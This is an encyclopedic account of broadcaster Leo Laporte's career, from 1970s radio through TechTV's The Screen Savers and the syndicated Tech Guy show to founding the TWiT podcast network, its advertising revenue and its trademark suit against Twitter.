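# Leo Laporte: career in radio, TechTV and the TWiT podcast network

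## Early radio, The Site and The Screen Savers, 1976–2004

Leo Laporte, born in New York City in 1956, is an American broadcaster who has made his living since 1991 by explaining computers to the public. He began on radio, moved into cable television, and in 2005 started a podcast, This Week in Tech, which grew into a company called TWiT. In radio, syndication means selling one programme to many stations to broadcast locally, and each station that carries it is called an affiliate. A podcast is an audio or video programme that people subscribe to and download over the internet. The Los Angeles Times report *Talk Radio Icon Says Ditto to Podcast*, from June 2005, put the medium's age at about a year. For nearly three decades before podcasting, Laporte could broadcast only through stations and channels that other people owned, and the owners' decisions ended several of his programmes.

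### From disc jockey to On Computers

Laporte entered Yale in 1973 to study Chinese history and dropped out in his junior year, in 1976, to work in radio. He started as a disc jockey, using the on-air names Dave Allen and Dan Hayes. According to his *Official Biography*, he worked in New Haven and later in Monterey, San Jose and San Francisco. He told the radio trade site All Access in *10 Questions with ... Leo Laporte* (2007) that he moved to talk and interviews in 1987, began discussing computers on those shows in the late 1980s, and covered only computers from 1991.

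By then Laporte had owned computers for years and, though not an engineer, had much more technical experience than a talk-show host needed. His first computer was an Atari 400, an early home machine, and he told All Access that he wrote for magazines to support the habit. In December 1984 the computer magazine Byte printed his review of Habadex, a program for the Macintosh, which Apple had released that year. From 1985 to 1988 he ran MacQueue, one of the first bulletin boards exclusively for Macintosh owners. Users dialled in to a bulletin board from their own computers to leave messages and swap files, and its operator had to keep it working. He also wrote two Macintosh programs, QDial and MacArc.

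Laporte hosted a general-interest midday programme until the growing popularity of Rush Limbaugh, the conservative talk host, forced him out, which led him to make a show entirely about computers. A station that could buy a popular national programme presumably had little reason to keep paying a local host to talk about everything, but a specialist was harder to replace. Laporte created On Computers in January 1991. It was itself syndicated to more than 60 stations, as well as to the American Forces Network, which broadcasts to US troops abroad.

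The program was a talk radio show about computers. According to an old version of Wikipedia's *Leo Laporte*, the co-host was John C. Dvorak, a columnist for PC Magazine and InfoWorld. The *Official Biography* gives the title as Dvorak On Computers, which suggests that Dvorak's name was the main draw. When asked in 2007 what Dvorak was really like, Laporte said he was "just a big teddy bear". The two worked together on and off for decades, and when Dvorak died in July 2026, Laporte and his panel paid tribute to him in TWiT's *Rest in Peace, Buzzkill* (2026).

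The biography also calls On Computers the most listened-to technology talk show in the country. That may well be true, but the claim is Laporte's own, and the number of stations carrying the show doesn't measure its audience. An earlier computer show, The Famous Computer Cafe, started on two Los Angeles stations in 1983, according to a history on the SWLing Post, a site for radio hobbyists. One version was a live daily half-hour that took listeners' phone calls. In 1985 the show reached San Francisco, Laporte's own market, and a non-commercial edition went out nationally by satellite. Laporte and Dvorak, by contrast, had a commercial network of some size, which lasted until July 1994. Laporte also presented Laporte on Computers on the San Francisco stations KSFO and KGO.

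### The Site and Dev Null

Laporte entered television through Ziff-Davis, a publisher of computer magazines that wanted to bring its expertise to the screen. In August 1994 the company launched The Personal Computing Show, a weekly half-hour for beginners on the cable channel CNBC and two smaller outlets. Jim Louderback and Gina Smith were its first co-hosts. Laporte, a managing editor at the company's television arm, wrote for the show and also co-hosted it, according to his biography. He and Smith also wrote a beginners' book, *101 Computer Answers You Need to Know*, which Ziff-Davis published in 1995. The programme did poorly, which a company spokesman blamed on its odd channels and time slots. Laporte meanwhile presented Internet!, a weekly half-hour on public television.

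The next attempt, The Site, was far bigger. Ziff-Davis produced the hour-long programme about the internet and its effects on ordinary life in San Francisco for MSNBC, Microsoft and NBC's joint news channel. It launched with the channel on July 15, 1996, ran Monday to Saturday, and could reach 35 million homes. Soledad O'Brien presented it. Laporte's best-known part on the show was a cartoon character.

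The cartoon was Dev Null, a programmers' joke on /dev/null, the destination on Unix computers that discards anything sent to it. For about five minutes a night, O'Brien sat at an espresso bar on the set and read out viewers' email, and Dev Null answered their computer questions and flirted with her. Laporte played him live in a motion-capture suit, which recorded his movements so that a Silicon Graphics workstation could animate the character in real time. He could hear O'Brien through an earpiece, but she could not see him, and they had no script. O'Brien later gave both as reasons the segment worked.

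The suit and the workstation made the job unusual for a radio host, but Laporte was still improvising spoken answers to listeners' computer questions.

Accounts differ on who created The Site and its animated co-host, Dev Null. NBC News sent one of its executives, David Bohrman, to San Francisco to create and launch the programme. Dev Null was also Bohrman's idea and followed experiments with virtual sets at NBC the year before. Laporte voiced the character, but the old Wikipedia article credits him with creating it, and his biography credits him with creating The Site.

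Laporte won a Northern California Emmy, a regional award, in 1997. The technology publisher InformIT specifies in its author's note that he won it for playing Dev Null. Profiles of Laporte usually say only that he won an Emmy, which most people associate with the national awards.

MSNBC dropped The Site in September 1997 as it was becoming an all-news channel. Coverage of the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, had already displaced the programme for two weeks. Ziff-Davis had by then announced its own television channel, and it rehired the staff of The Site to build it.

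### ZDTV and The Screen Savers

The new venture was ZDTV, a 24-hour cable channel about computers and the internet. Ziff-Davis backed it with $100 million and signed up 11 founding advertisers, including IBM and Microsoft. Its chief executive, Larry Wangberg, wanted the channel to be to computing what CNN was to news. Six weeks before the launch, the San Francisco Examiner (1998) reported Wangberg's view that the computer market was big enough for its own channel. It also reported that the country had about 107 million computer users.

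ZDTV's main difficulty was getting local cable companies to carry it. Other new channels of the time were paying those companies launch fees of $100 million to $150 million, but Ziff-Davis declined to pay. ZDTV therefore opened on May 11, 1998 only in Las Vegas, Detroit, parts of Maine and some towns near Atlanta, and reached the rest of the country by satellite that August. It made about six hours of programmes a day and filled the other eighteen with repeats.

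The Screen Savers aired live from San Francisco every weekday from the channel's first day. Laporte created the show and presented it with Kate Botello, who had been working in technical support at Ziff-Davis. Botello had studied theatre and caught Laporte's attention by doing a Judy Garland impression while installing a printer.

The programme needed enough material for a live hour every weekday, and much of it came from viewers. Each edition opened with a few minutes of talk about the day's technology news, sometimes with an online poll. Then a viewer called in with a problem, by telephone or netcam (as webcams were then called), and the hosts tried to solve it on air. In the early years, a segment for newcomers called Leo's Boot Camp followed. The rest of the hour alternated more calls with interviews and short regular items, such as a website of the night and a program worth downloading.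 The show closed with emailed questions. The running order was flexible enough to accommodate a difficult call, and the calls cost almost nothing to produce.

The Screen Savers grew to 90 minutes in April 2001, when the channel filled most of its daytime with live news. The show went back to an hour in January 2003, partly because of scheduling conflicts and partly because the staff found 90 minutes too hard to fill.

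Botello left in April 2000 to present the channel's video-game programme, and Patrick Norton replaced her as co-host. According to an old copy of Wikipedia's *Patrick Norton*, he had an English degree and had tested hardware for several computer magazines, and he also became the programme's managing editor. Yoshi DeHerrera rebuilt and modified computers in his own segment, Megan Morrone appeared until 2003, and Kevin Rose, who would later take over as host, joined in the last years. In 2002 the programme moved from a cramped set that resembled a basement to a larger one that had room for a studio audience and for LAN parties, where people link their computers in one room to play games together. The thousandth episode aired on December 17, 2002.

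Laporte also presented the channel's other help programme, Call for Help, which was meant for beginners. In PC Perspective's *rons inside perspective* (2004), a columnist who worked as a technician wrote that he sent his clients to Call for Help and watched The Screen Savers himself, to pick up the odd thing he did not know and to enjoy the sillier questions. His one complaint was that people who watched the channel came away thinking they knew as much as a trained technician. Digital Trends' *i want my techtv* praised the channel for serving "both the geeks and the newbies" and called Laporte the glue that held it together. Both columnists were enthusiasts writing about something they had lost or were about to lose, so their columns are good evidence of what the programme meant to its regular viewers, but not of how many there were.

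The published figures are for the channel, not the programme. In August 2000, when ZDTV was renamed TechTV, Time Warner Cable agreed to carry it. The channel's Joseph Gillespie told The San Francisco Examiner (2000) that the deal gave the channel access to more than 12 million consumers and to the country's largest television market. By early 2003 about 40 million homes could receive TechTV, but its ratings were around 0.1. If that was a percentage of the homes that could receive the channel, as cable ratings often are, the average audience was about 40,000 homes, though individual programmes could do better. One ranking placed TechTV first among all cable networks for men aged 25 to 54 in 2002, which is hard to reconcile with a rating of 0.1 unless the ranking measured the make-up of the audience rather than its size.

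### The sale to Comcast and Laporte's exit

TechTV's audience was too small to support a national channel, and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen covered its losses for most of its life. His investment company, Vulcan Ventures, bought a third of ZDTV for $54 million in November 1998. Ziff-Davis, which wanted to reduce its debts, completed the sale of the remaining two-thirds to Vulcan for about $205 million in January 2000. The channel then lost several advertisers when the dot-com boom ended. It laid off about 130 people in November 2001 and another 50 the following April, and replaced most of its live news with bought-in series. An executive familiar with the business put Allen's operating losses from 2000 to the spring of 2003 at $120 million. In May 2003 the channel hired a banker to look for a partner or a buyer.

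Comcast, then the largest cable company in the United States, announced on March 25, 2004 that it would buy TechTV. People close to the talks put the price at just under $300 million. Comcast already owned G4, a young channel about video games, and planned to merge the two. TechTV was in 43 million homes and the combined channel would be in 44 million, so nearly all of the reach came from TechTV. That reach mattered more than TechTV's programmes. In early May, TechTV announced that it would cut 285 jobs in San Francisco and offer 80 to 100 of those employees jobs in Los Angeles. The merged channel, G4techTV, began on May 28. Gillespie said in 2018 that television had been too slow and too expensive for a subject that moved so fast, and that the internet had proved the better place to publish about technology.

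The Screen Savers moved to Los Angeles in September 2004 without Norton. Within three months G4 had shifted its focus towards games and pop culture and parted with its staff. One of them, Dan Huard, then admitted that many of the "live" calls since the move had been staged. In March 2005 G4 replaced the programme with Attack of the Show!

Laporte had already left before any of that, and accounts of why differ. According to Wikipedia's history of G4, the merger caused him to leave because of a contract dispute, and some viewers were blaming the merger as early as May 2004. According to the old Wikipedia biography, he left over a dispute with Vulcan, partly about stock ownership and partly about the end of Call for Help. In this account, his contract ran until March 31, and when he didn't appear on The Screen Savers on April 1, viewers thought it was an April Fool's joke.

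The second account is more detailed but less well supported. It cites no source for the dispute, and its claim that Laporte left The Screen Savers before he left the channel is hard to reconcile with viewers noticing his absence from the programme the day after his contract expired. Laporte's *Official Biography* confirms that Call for Help was cancelled in the United States but does not mention a quarrel or stock. In its own company history, TWiT says only that the channel was "sold and dismantled" and that the hosts and producers went on to other jobs.

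The link to the sale is therefore the better documented of the two accounts, though the record mostly supports the timing. Both accounts may describe the same event. Comcast did not complete its purchase until May 10, so if Laporte's contract lapsed on March 31, six days after the announcement, any dispute over it would have been with Vulcan, which still owned the network. A dispute over stock would be especially plausible just after a buyer for that stock was announced, but that is a guess, and the claim about stock remains unsourced.

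When Laporte left TechTV, he had been presenting a weekend programme on KFI, a Los Angeles radio station, since January 2004. He soon took Call for Help to Toronto for a Canadian broadcaster. Norton, Rose and Dvorak joined him again a year later on This Week in Tech.

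## The Tech Guy and the call-in help format, 2004–2022

Laporte's two new jobs in 2004, on KFI and in Toronto, used the same format. A caller describes a problem with a computer, phone or television. The host, who cannot see or touch the machine, has to ask questions, guess the cause and explain it in words the caller can act on. The explanation also has to interest the rest of the audience, most of whom do not have that problem.

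### Call for Help in Toronto and Vancouver

Call for Help had aired live every weekday on TechTV since 1998. The channel sometimes had to supply the technology it was explaining. In Status-Q's *An early webcam TV appearance* (2019), a guest whom Laporte interviewed by webcam in October 1999 recalls that the producers sent a camera in advance and that using it was quite a challenge.

In August 2004 Rogers, a cable company that co-owned and ran TechTV's sister channel in Canada, hired Laporte to make a Canadian version of Call for Help in Toronto. Child of TV's *TV For The Geek In Us* (2005) offers a commercial explanation for the revival: Rogers had started a technology channel, the American merger was turning it into a games channel, viewers were leaving, and the broadcasting licence would come up for renewal.

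Laporte flew up from California for one week a month to tape a month of episodes, which meant giving up live calls. Viewers emailed their questions in advance, and the producers arranged for them to phone in during the taping. As Child of TV pointed out, this allowed more research and more accurate answers but made the show less spontaneous. Laporte had two Canadian co-hosts, Amber MacArthur and Andy Walker. Walker was known for explaining technology with groceries, and once built a transistor out of cheddar cheese and tomato juice.

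The programme sold abroad, first to the HOW TO Channel in Australia and then to G4, the American channel that had absorbed TechTV. TechTV had previously made the show in San Francisco. G4 reached 53 million homes, according to Cartt.ca's *Canadian-made tech show to air on G4 in U.S*. The American run began on August 29, 2005. Two days later, Walker announced that he was leaving because his new contract would have cut his pay. In June 2006 the Canadian channel put more than 50 hours of episodes on Google Video, according to Cartt.ca's *G4TechTV's Leo Laporte on Google Video* (2006).

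In 2007 Rogers moved production to Vancouver, gave the work to Greedy Productions and renamed the show The Lab with Leo Laporte. Rogers' *G4techTV Canada revamps hit show Call for Help with Vancouver-based Greedy Productions* (2007) promised a quicker pace and a sleeker look, but the show remained a daily hour of viewers' calls, emails and product demonstrations. In *The Lab With Leo Laporte*, Laporte wrote that he would offer the show to American networks once he had finished a few episodes. He still commuted, and Penmachine (2007), the blog of a Vancouver podcaster who appeared as a guest, reported more than 30 episodes by June, all from monthly visits.

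No American network took The Lab, and Rogers cancelled it in early 2008. The same podcaster, Derek Miller, wrote in a comment on Bollwitt's *No More Lab With Leo* that Laporte had told him Rogers wanted a daily live broadcast, which Laporte could not do without moving to Canada. This is Laporte's account at second hand, and Rogers may have had other reasons, but it fits how the show worked. According to Penmachine's *Farewell to the Lab* (2008), nobody at the February taping knew it would be the last. Apart from reruns, the programme ended that May, ten years after Call for Help began.

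### The Tech Guy on KFI and in syndication

Radio let Laporte broadcast live without leaving California. The Tech Guy began on KFI on January 3, 2004, while he was still working for TechTV. His notes for that day are online as TWiT's *Ask The Tech Guys 1* (2004), a title the series adopted much later. He apologised for technical difficulties, promised to have a studio built by the end of the month, and wondered whether he would ever do more than 9,999 shows. His only advice in the notes was that hiding a home wireless network's name does not protect it, contrary to common belief, and can slow it down.

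For three years the show aired only on KFI in Los Angeles. In late 2006, with his KFI contract about to expire, Laporte hinted that he would stay with the station's owner, Clear Channel, only if the programme went national. Premiere Radio Networks, later renamed Premiere Networks, agreed to syndicate it, and the national version started on February 17, 2007 with eleven stations. By mid-March, All Access listed 16 markets and XM Satellite Radio.

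The later affiliate counts need dates, because people quote them as if they conflicted. The show had passed 100 affiliates by the summer of 2011, and its own station list had more than 200 by 2021. Radio World reported about 160 US stations plus Sirius XM, a count that presumably dates from between those years. Premiere Networks' *Leo Laporte, Host of “The Tech Guy,” Announces Radio Retirement* (2022) gave "more than 200" in November 2022. Introducing an October episode, Laporte referred to "a whole bunch of stations" and said he heard different numbers all the time, according to TWiT's *The Tech Guy Episode 1935 Transcript* (2022).

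The size of the audience is uncertain. TWiT's *PR Info*, a page for publicists, claimed an average quarter-hour audience of 500,000, which would mean about that many people were listening at any given moment. In November 2022 Laporte guessed that the show had 500,000 listeners over a whole weekend. Somebody had once told him a million, and he halved the figure to be cautious. Listeners come and go over six hours of radio, so the weekend total should be well above the quarter-hour average. Either the audience had shrunk a great deal or one of the figures is wrong. Kim Komando, who had the biggest computer-help show on American radio, had about 2.25 million weekly listeners in 2008.

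Laporte broadcast from 11 a.m. to 2 p.m. Pacific time on Saturdays and Sundays. Some affiliates carried both days and others only one, and they could air the show later. WTAQ in Green Bay, Wisconsin, lists it on its programme page, *Leo Laporte, the Tech Guy*, for Sunday evenings from six to nine, when it was too late to call in. Specialists on cars, photography, space, travel and home theatre had regular slots between calls. One of them, Scott Wilkinson, hosted a whole weekend while Laporte was on holiday and wrote about it in Sound & Vision's *My Debut as a Radio Talk Show Host*.

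### How Laporte handled a call

Laporte told All Access in 2007 that for every caller trying to keep a ten-year-old computer running, five wanted to know what their next gadget would do. The repair calls illustrate the format better, though, because the host can get those wrong.

A good example comes from the show of November 20, 2022 (TWiT, *The Tech Guy Episode 1946 Transcript*, 2022). Dana, a caller from California, had a 2017 27-inch iMac that worked once it was running but started very slowly and sometimes needed restarting twice. Laporte asked how far it got, and when Dana said the icons took several minutes to appear, he answered, "Your hard drive is failing."

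He then explained how a failing drive could slow a computer without stopping it. As a spinning disk ages, parts of it become harder to read, and the computer has to retry them. If each bad patch adds a second and there are a thousand of them, starting up takes minutes. Listeners can follow this without technical knowledge and apply it to any old computer with a spinning disk. To show how hard it is to replace an iMac's drive, he mentioned that the job requires a giant suction cup.

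Dana asked whether to erase everything and reinstall. Laporte thought that would probably fix the problem, which doesn't quite fit his first diagnosis. He reasoned that reinstalling would refresh a drive that was merely old, whereas a more serious fault would come back, so reinstalling would also help show which problem it was. Either way, Dana should back up first. If the fault returned, a repair shop could replace the iMac's Fusion Drive, a spinning disk paired with a small solid-state drive, with a single large solid-state drive.

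Laporte then passed on an easier suggestion from someone in the show's online chat room, which was to copy the whole internal drive to an external one and start the computer from the copy. Dana already made such a copy as a backup but had never thought of starting from it. Because Dana, Laporte and the chat room were all part of the conversation, they found a solution that an expert working alone or a producer preparing the answer beforehand might have missed.

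Laporte was less sure about how to connect the external drive. He guessed that the iMac's fastest port was USB 2 and then, when Dana described a small lightning symbol, Thunderbolt 2. The 2017 model has USB 3 and Thunderbolt 3, both faster than the versions he named. But he had told Dana to find out which port was fastest and buy a drive to match, and that advice works whichever port it is. The call took about seven minutes.

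Laporte also changed his mind on air. Earlier in the same show, a man named Chip asked about the Owlcam, a dashboard camera that uploads pictures over the mobile network. Laporte had owned one, felt let down when the maker got into trouble, and said he would not recommend it under its new owners. He told Chip that he was no expert and sent him to the reviews at Wirecutter. A few minutes later, after hearing that Chip wanted evidence if someone stole the car, he decided that the Owlcam was probably the right choice.

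### One recording for radio and the internet

From his studio in Petaluma, north of San Francisco, Laporte sent the show over a digital phone line to Premiere, which relayed it to the stations by satellite. TWiT, his podcast company, streamed video of the same broadcast and released it afterwards as a podcast. To protect the affiliates, Premiere's contract at first required TWiT to mute the callers on the video stream and delay episodes by up to a week. When Laporte renewed the deal in June 2011, Premiere let TWiT post episodes within hours and sell advertising on them, while the radio stations kept their own advertising.

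When the stations broke for advertisements and news, the stream carried on, so its audience heard parts of the programme that radio listeners did not. During one break on November 20, a caller named Mike, who could not get a verification link to work on his blog, stayed on the line while Laporte offered to look at the blogging software at home. Laporte then handed the microphone for eight minutes to his car specialist, Sam Abuelsamid, who advised on buying a used electric Porsche and storing a Cadillac over the winter. The podcast kept this material but dropped the commercials, and ran for about two hours, compared with three on the radio.

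Laporte put the podcast's audience at 50,000 to 60,000 an episode, roughly a tenth of his guess for radio, but he made it clear that he preferred the podcast audience. He told Abuelsamid that the radio listeners were casual, mostly older, and had "generic printer problems". Later in that show, a man called Ben called to say he was building his own version of the Linux operating system from its separate parts. Laporte was delighted. He explained Linux to the other listeners, compared the project to an expert ski run, and promised more calls like it on the podcast. Such calls would probably have baffled the beginners Call for Help was made for.

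### The end of the radio show

On Saturday, November 19, 2022, the comedian Steve Martin called the show to announce that Laporte was leaving, as TWiT's *The Secret Is Out!* (2022) reported. Martin was a fan who had sent Laporte a message on Twitter some 15 years earlier. Laporte had not wanted to break the news himself, and he wanted it out before Premiere's press release on Monday. His call screener, Kim Schaffer, worked for the radio company, which had still not told her anything, but Laporte had warned her himself.

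In that press release Laporte said that after 46 years in radio he would like to see what Sunday brunch was like. He gave Abuelsamid a blunter reason during a commercial break, when the radio audience could not hear. Premiere was selling so few advertisements that his statements were showing "minus $25,000", and he was not sure whether he owed the money. He called this "the precipitating thing". He did not say what period each statement covered, and Premiere spoke publicly only of a successful partnership. The losses explain why he left when he did, but he also wanted his Saturdays back, and he said it had taken him 19 years to trust TWiT to support him without a day job.

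Premiere Networks gave the date of Laporte's last show as January 1, 2023, but that day's episode, TWiT's *The Tech Guy 1955* (2023), is a compilation of calls from 2022. The last new show was on December 18, 2022. According to TWiT's *Ask The Tech Guys 1954* (2022), callers to the final live show asked ordinary questions about skipping the Windows 11 password and copying VHS tapes. The music included "My Way" and "Take This Job and Shove It".

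Rich DeMuro, a technology reporter at the Los Angeles television station KTLA who had often filled in for Laporte, took over on January 7 with Rich on Tech. Premiere now had one live programme a week instead of two.

Laporte's own replacement for the radio show, the podcast Ask The Tech Guys, started the next day with Mikah Sargent as co-host. Laporte (2023), in *Time to Ask The Tech Guys*, described it as the same show without "the attendant radio cruft", meaning mostly 19 minutes of commercials an hour. The podcast would have at most three advertisements per episode and two hands-on demonstrations a week, and callers would use Zoom so the hosts could see them. Laporte was glad that he would no longer have to break off at awkward moments to fit the radio schedule, but he still planned to limit the length of calls to keep up the pace. TWiT used the old podcast feed, so existing subscribers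 did not have to do anything, and carried on the numbering from 1956. KFI's page for Laporte continued to list episodes until at least number 2035, just after one about the CrowdStrike computer outage of July 2024. TWiT later turned the podcast into Hands-On Tech.

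## Founding TWiT and paying for it, 2005–2026

In early 2005 Laporte had a weekend show on KFI and spent one week a month in Toronto, which left most of his weekdays free. He told Radio World six years later that he had needed something to fill the time, so he started a podcast with old friends from TechTV. By his own account, he had no plan to turn it into a business.

### This Week in Tech

That January, Laporte spent a day at Macworld Expo, a San Francisco trade show for Apple products, and then had dinner at a brewpub with several former colleagues. He happened to have a microphone and recorder, so he recorded 20 minutes of their conversation and posted it on his website. According to TWiT, tens of thousands of people downloaded it within a few days, and TechTV fans asked for more.

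The weekly show began on April 17, 2005. Laporte's post from that day, on the page for TWiT's *This Week in Tech 1* (2005), describes a 34-minute conversation over Skype, an internet calling service, with Patrick Norton, Kevin Rose and Robert Heron, a former TechTV producer. They discussed mobile phones, Rose's new web show and the end of TechTV. Laporte planned to do the show every week with a changing cast, and asked whether anyone wanted to design a logo. But in a message for the reunion show, transcribed in TWiT's *This Week in Tech 1000 Transcript* (2024), Rose recalled travelling up to record the first episode in a tiny back office. If the 2005 post is right, he was thinking of a later episode.

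Laporte first called the podcast Revenge of the Screen Savers, after the panel's old programme, but G4 told him it was keeping the rights to the name. The second episode went out as "Return of the", followed by a bleep, and Laporte asked listeners for alternatives. One suggested This Week in Geek, which he changed to This Week in Tech. G4's owner, Comcast, later let the trademark lapse, and in May 2015 Laporte's company used it for a new weekly programme, The New Screen Savers.

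By the autumn of 2005, several of the original panelists were moving on to other projects. Laporte became the only permanent host and invited different guests each week, mostly technology journalists and people from the industry, so the show could continue if anyone but him left. He introduces the panel and brings up the week's headlines, and the guests argue about them and often wander off the subject. At the end, each guest plugs their own work.

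The episodes soon grew to about two hours. According to *Leo Laporte on Monetizing Podcasts*, an attendee's notes from a 2006 talk, Laporte said that more than 20,000 listeners had said in a poll that they wanted the longer format and a more technical show.

A New York Times profile, which ran in Oregon's Bend Bulletin as *Talking tech and building an empire on podcasts* (2011), describes Laporte recording a show in a cottage in Petaluma. He sat on a giant rubber ball, mixing the sound, switching the video and looking things up on Google while he ran the discussion. Up to 1,500 people typed in the chat room and corrected the panel as it spoke. John C. Dvorak, by then a regular, called this "real-time fact checking". It suits a show whose guests speak off the cuff, though it catches only mistakes that someone in the chat room recognises.

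In September 2015 Laporte dropped Dvorak from the panel after Dvorak suggested on Twitter that Laporte was biased. Laporte apologised within days, but Dvorak did not return until December 2018.

### From one show to a network

Security Now, the network's second podcast, started on August 19, 2005 with an episode about computer worms. Steve Gibson, a programmer, goes through the week's security news and then explains one subject at length, while Laporte asks questions on the listener's behalf. The show averaged about 100,000 downloads an episode in 2006, a large audience for long explanations of computer security. At the end of 2015 it ranked fourth among American technology podcasts on iTunes, ahead of all the network's other weekly shows, including This Week in Tech.

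Laporte designed the later shows to recreate parts of TechTV, with each show covering one subject. Audio was cheap to make, and the subjects could be narrow. He told the 2006 audience that somebody making a programme about golf doesn't have to please people who dislike golf. A cable channel with one schedule had limited room to specialise in this way, but a podcaster could publish separate shows for Mac owners and Windows users on the same day. By October 2006, Podcast User Magazine (2006) was reporting the launch of a TWiT.tv network with 10 technology podcasts.

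Laporte also tried to rename podcasting. Apple was claiming rights over the word "pod", and he thought "podcast" wrongly implied that listeners needed an iPod. In a keynote that autumn he proposed "netcast", as Colette Vogele recorded in *PME* (2006). He then polled visitors to his website. After about 11,000 votes, 44% wanted to keep "podcast" because it was too late to change. TWiT kept using "netcast" for years, but hardly anyone else adopted it.

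TWiT added video in 2008, live and for download. Laporte told TechRadar, in *'This Week in Tech' podcaster Leo Laporte*, that viewers were tolerant because they knew the broadcast was informal and "not CNN". In 2011, with a new studio, he told Radio World that he wanted to be the CNN of technology broadcasting. The head of ZDTV had made the same comparison 13 years earlier.

### Why Laporte accepted advertising

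In the third episode of This Week in Tech, Laporte said that the show would always be free and never carry advertising. Listeners paid for it through one-off gifts or small automatic payments, and he spent the money on web hosting, microphones and recorders.

Every download uses bandwidth, so a free show costs more to distribute as its audience grows. When Apple built a podcast directory into iTunes in the summer of 2005, demand overwhelmed the servers, and on July 4 Laporte announced a sponsorship deal with America Online. He had preferred BitTorrent, which lets downloaders share the cost by passing pieces of a file to one another. But BitTorrent didn't give him the accurate audience count that advertisers wanted.

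Visa and Dell became the network's first big advertisers on September 5, 2006. The network took advertising mainly to cover the cost of adding shows. Laporte gave another reason in his talk that year, saying he had turned down earlier offers because he was waiting for famous names, which would prove that podcasting was a serious place to advertise. This doesn't fit well with the promise in episode three, since by 2006, at least, he seems to have been waiting for better advertisers rather than avoiding advertising.

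The later figures suggest that donations alone could not have paid for the network. In 2010 listeners were giving about $20,000 a month, or $240,000 a year. Advertising that year brought in roughly twenty times as much.

Some listeners objected at once. According to the attendee's notes, one complaint was that "you'll never be honest about Dell again". Laporte replied that technology magazines and websites had the same conflict of interest. He was not sure why people minded it more in a podcast, and wondered whether podcasts were more intimate. The attendee was paraphrasing, so the comparison with magazines may be partly the attendee's own.

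It is a weak reply, because being common doesn't make the conflict any smaller. Laporte said in the same talk that podcast advertising worked because people felt they were the hosts' friends, which also gives listeners a reason to worry. At a magazine, one person usually sells the advertisement and another writes the review, but on This Week in Tech the man discussing the products also read the commercials. He would even ask the panel to recommend a book during advertisements for Audible, which sells audiobooks.

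He came closer to an answer in the keynote that Vogele attended, where he said that the relationship with listeners was the most important thing a podcaster had and what advertisers most wanted. If so, a host who misled listeners about Dell would damage the relationship he was selling. That gives him a reason to be honest, but it doesn't help listeners tell whether he is.

Laporte also criticised the usual way of pricing advertisements, by the thousand listeners, as an "old media" method that suited podcasting badly because nobody knew how many downloads were played. His company adopted it anyway, with rates starting at $40 per thousand listeners in 2010, when commercial broadcasters typically charged $5 to $15. In 2011 Laporte quoted $80 per thousand for one long commercial, read by the host, in a show that carried only one commercial per half hour.

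### What the company earned

TWiT is a private company, and nearly all its published totals are unaudited figures from Laporte. The Next Web's *Leo Laporte Explains the Future of Mass Media* (2009) reported a talk he gave to online journalists, and he gave later figures to Marketplace for *Podcasting’s audience (and its profits) are growing* (2014). He mentioned others around recordings of his own shows.

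| Year | Revenue | Other figures | Who gave the revenue figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $1.5 million | About $350,000 in costs, seven employees | Laporte, in October 2009 |
| 2010 | $4–5 million in advertising (forecast) | 5 million downloads a month, 23 shows | Podtrac, a podcast advertising firm |
| 2014 | $6 million in advertising | 5 million downloads a month, 30 shows | Laporte, in November 2014 |
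| 2015 | $7 million (forecast) | | Laporte, in March 2015 |
| 2016 | Almost $10 million | | Laporte |

The 2009 figures give a surplus of $1.15 million, a margin of about 77%. That is very high, and the $350,000 in costs may well be incomplete. Divided among seven employees, it comes to $50,000 each, with nothing left for equipment or rent, so it probably excludes Laporte's own pay.

Some of TWiT's savings were real, though. Laporte told Radio World that an hour of programming cost him $1,000, compared with $5,000 to $7,000 for conventional television, and that TechTV had needed about $50 million a year. TWiT filmed with consumer camcorders, had one person run the whole control desk, and broadcast live, which reduced editing costs. AOL, YouTube and several other companies distributed the shows using their own bandwidth. This saved TWiT a lot of money, as its episodes used around 950 terabytes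 a month by February 2014.

Monthly downloads were about 5 million in both 2010 and 2014, although the network had added seven shows. If both counts are right, advertising revenue rose because TWiT sold more advertisements or charged more for them, while roughly the same number of downloads was spread across more shows. The 2014 figures come to $100 in advertising per thousand downloads. Three commercials at Laporte's quoted rate of $80 would have brought in $240, so either many slots went unsold or many sponsors paid much less than that rate.

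The 2016 figure is also uncertain. On This Week in Tech that year, Laporte cited a report that podcast advertising was worth $57 million in total and said that, if so, he had a quarter of it. A quarter would be about $14 million, but he may have meant only that the report's total was too low.

The company spent part of its income on larger studios. In July 2011 it moved within Petaluma from the cottage to the Brick House, which had four sets and 30 cameras. Listeners contributed a quarter of a million dollars towards the building. The Eastside Studio replaced it on August 21, 2016. At its largest, the company employed as many as 30 people besides the hosts.

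### The lawsuit against Twitter

Laporte was using the name TWiT a year before Twitter launched, and the similarity worried him early on. He discussed it with Evan Williams, one of Twitter's founders, on the TWiT show net@night in March 2007. In 2009 Laporte wrote to Twitter to complain that it might be moving into his business. Williams emailed back telling him not to worry, because Twitter was not expanding into audio or video under its own name. Some accounts misdate the on-air conversation to 2009, the year of the email.

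In May 2017 Twitter announced that it would carry original video programmes. TWiT tried to settle the matter privately, then sued in a California federal court in January 2018, accusing Twitter of infringing its trademark and breaking an agreement (AppleInsider, *Podcast network TWiT sues Twitter for trademark infringement*). TWiT said the two sides had agreed on air that Twitter would stay out of audio and video and TWiT would stay out of microblogging.

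Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case on May 30, 2018. *TWiT’s Trademark Lawsuit Against Twitter Sent Back to the Drawing Board*, on Eric Goldman's blog, is the most useful explanation. The judge listened to the recording of the 2007 show and did not hear the elements of a contract. The email did not establish a contract either, because "don't worry" is not a specific promise to do or refrain from doing anything. Without a promise, TWiT could not argue that it had relied on one, or that Twitter had made one in bad faith.

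The trademark claim failed because TWiT had not identified clearly enough what Twitter was doing that infringed its mark. The judge never decided whether the names were confusingly similar, and left TWiT free to file the claim again with more detail. The blog's writer, who had been a guest on a TWiT show, doubted that it would get far, questioning whether anyone watching a video on Twitter would think it came from TWiT. The writer had some sympathy over the email, since a founder could still dash off a reply to a letter like Laporte's in 2009, while by 2018 it would have gone to Twitter's lawyers.

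TWiT also failed to have Durie Tangri, the law firm defending Twitter, removed from the case. The firm had once represented TWiT, but according to Law360's *TWiT, LLC et al v. Twitter Inc* (2018), the judge found that the earlier work was not "substantially related" to the lawsuit.

### Club TWiT and the cuts

The company's larger problem was its dependence on advertisers. In late 2023, Laporte wrote in TWiT's *A Heartfelt Farewell* that podcasting had suffered since the start of the Covid pandemic because the number of shows had grown enormously while the number of advertisers had shrunk.

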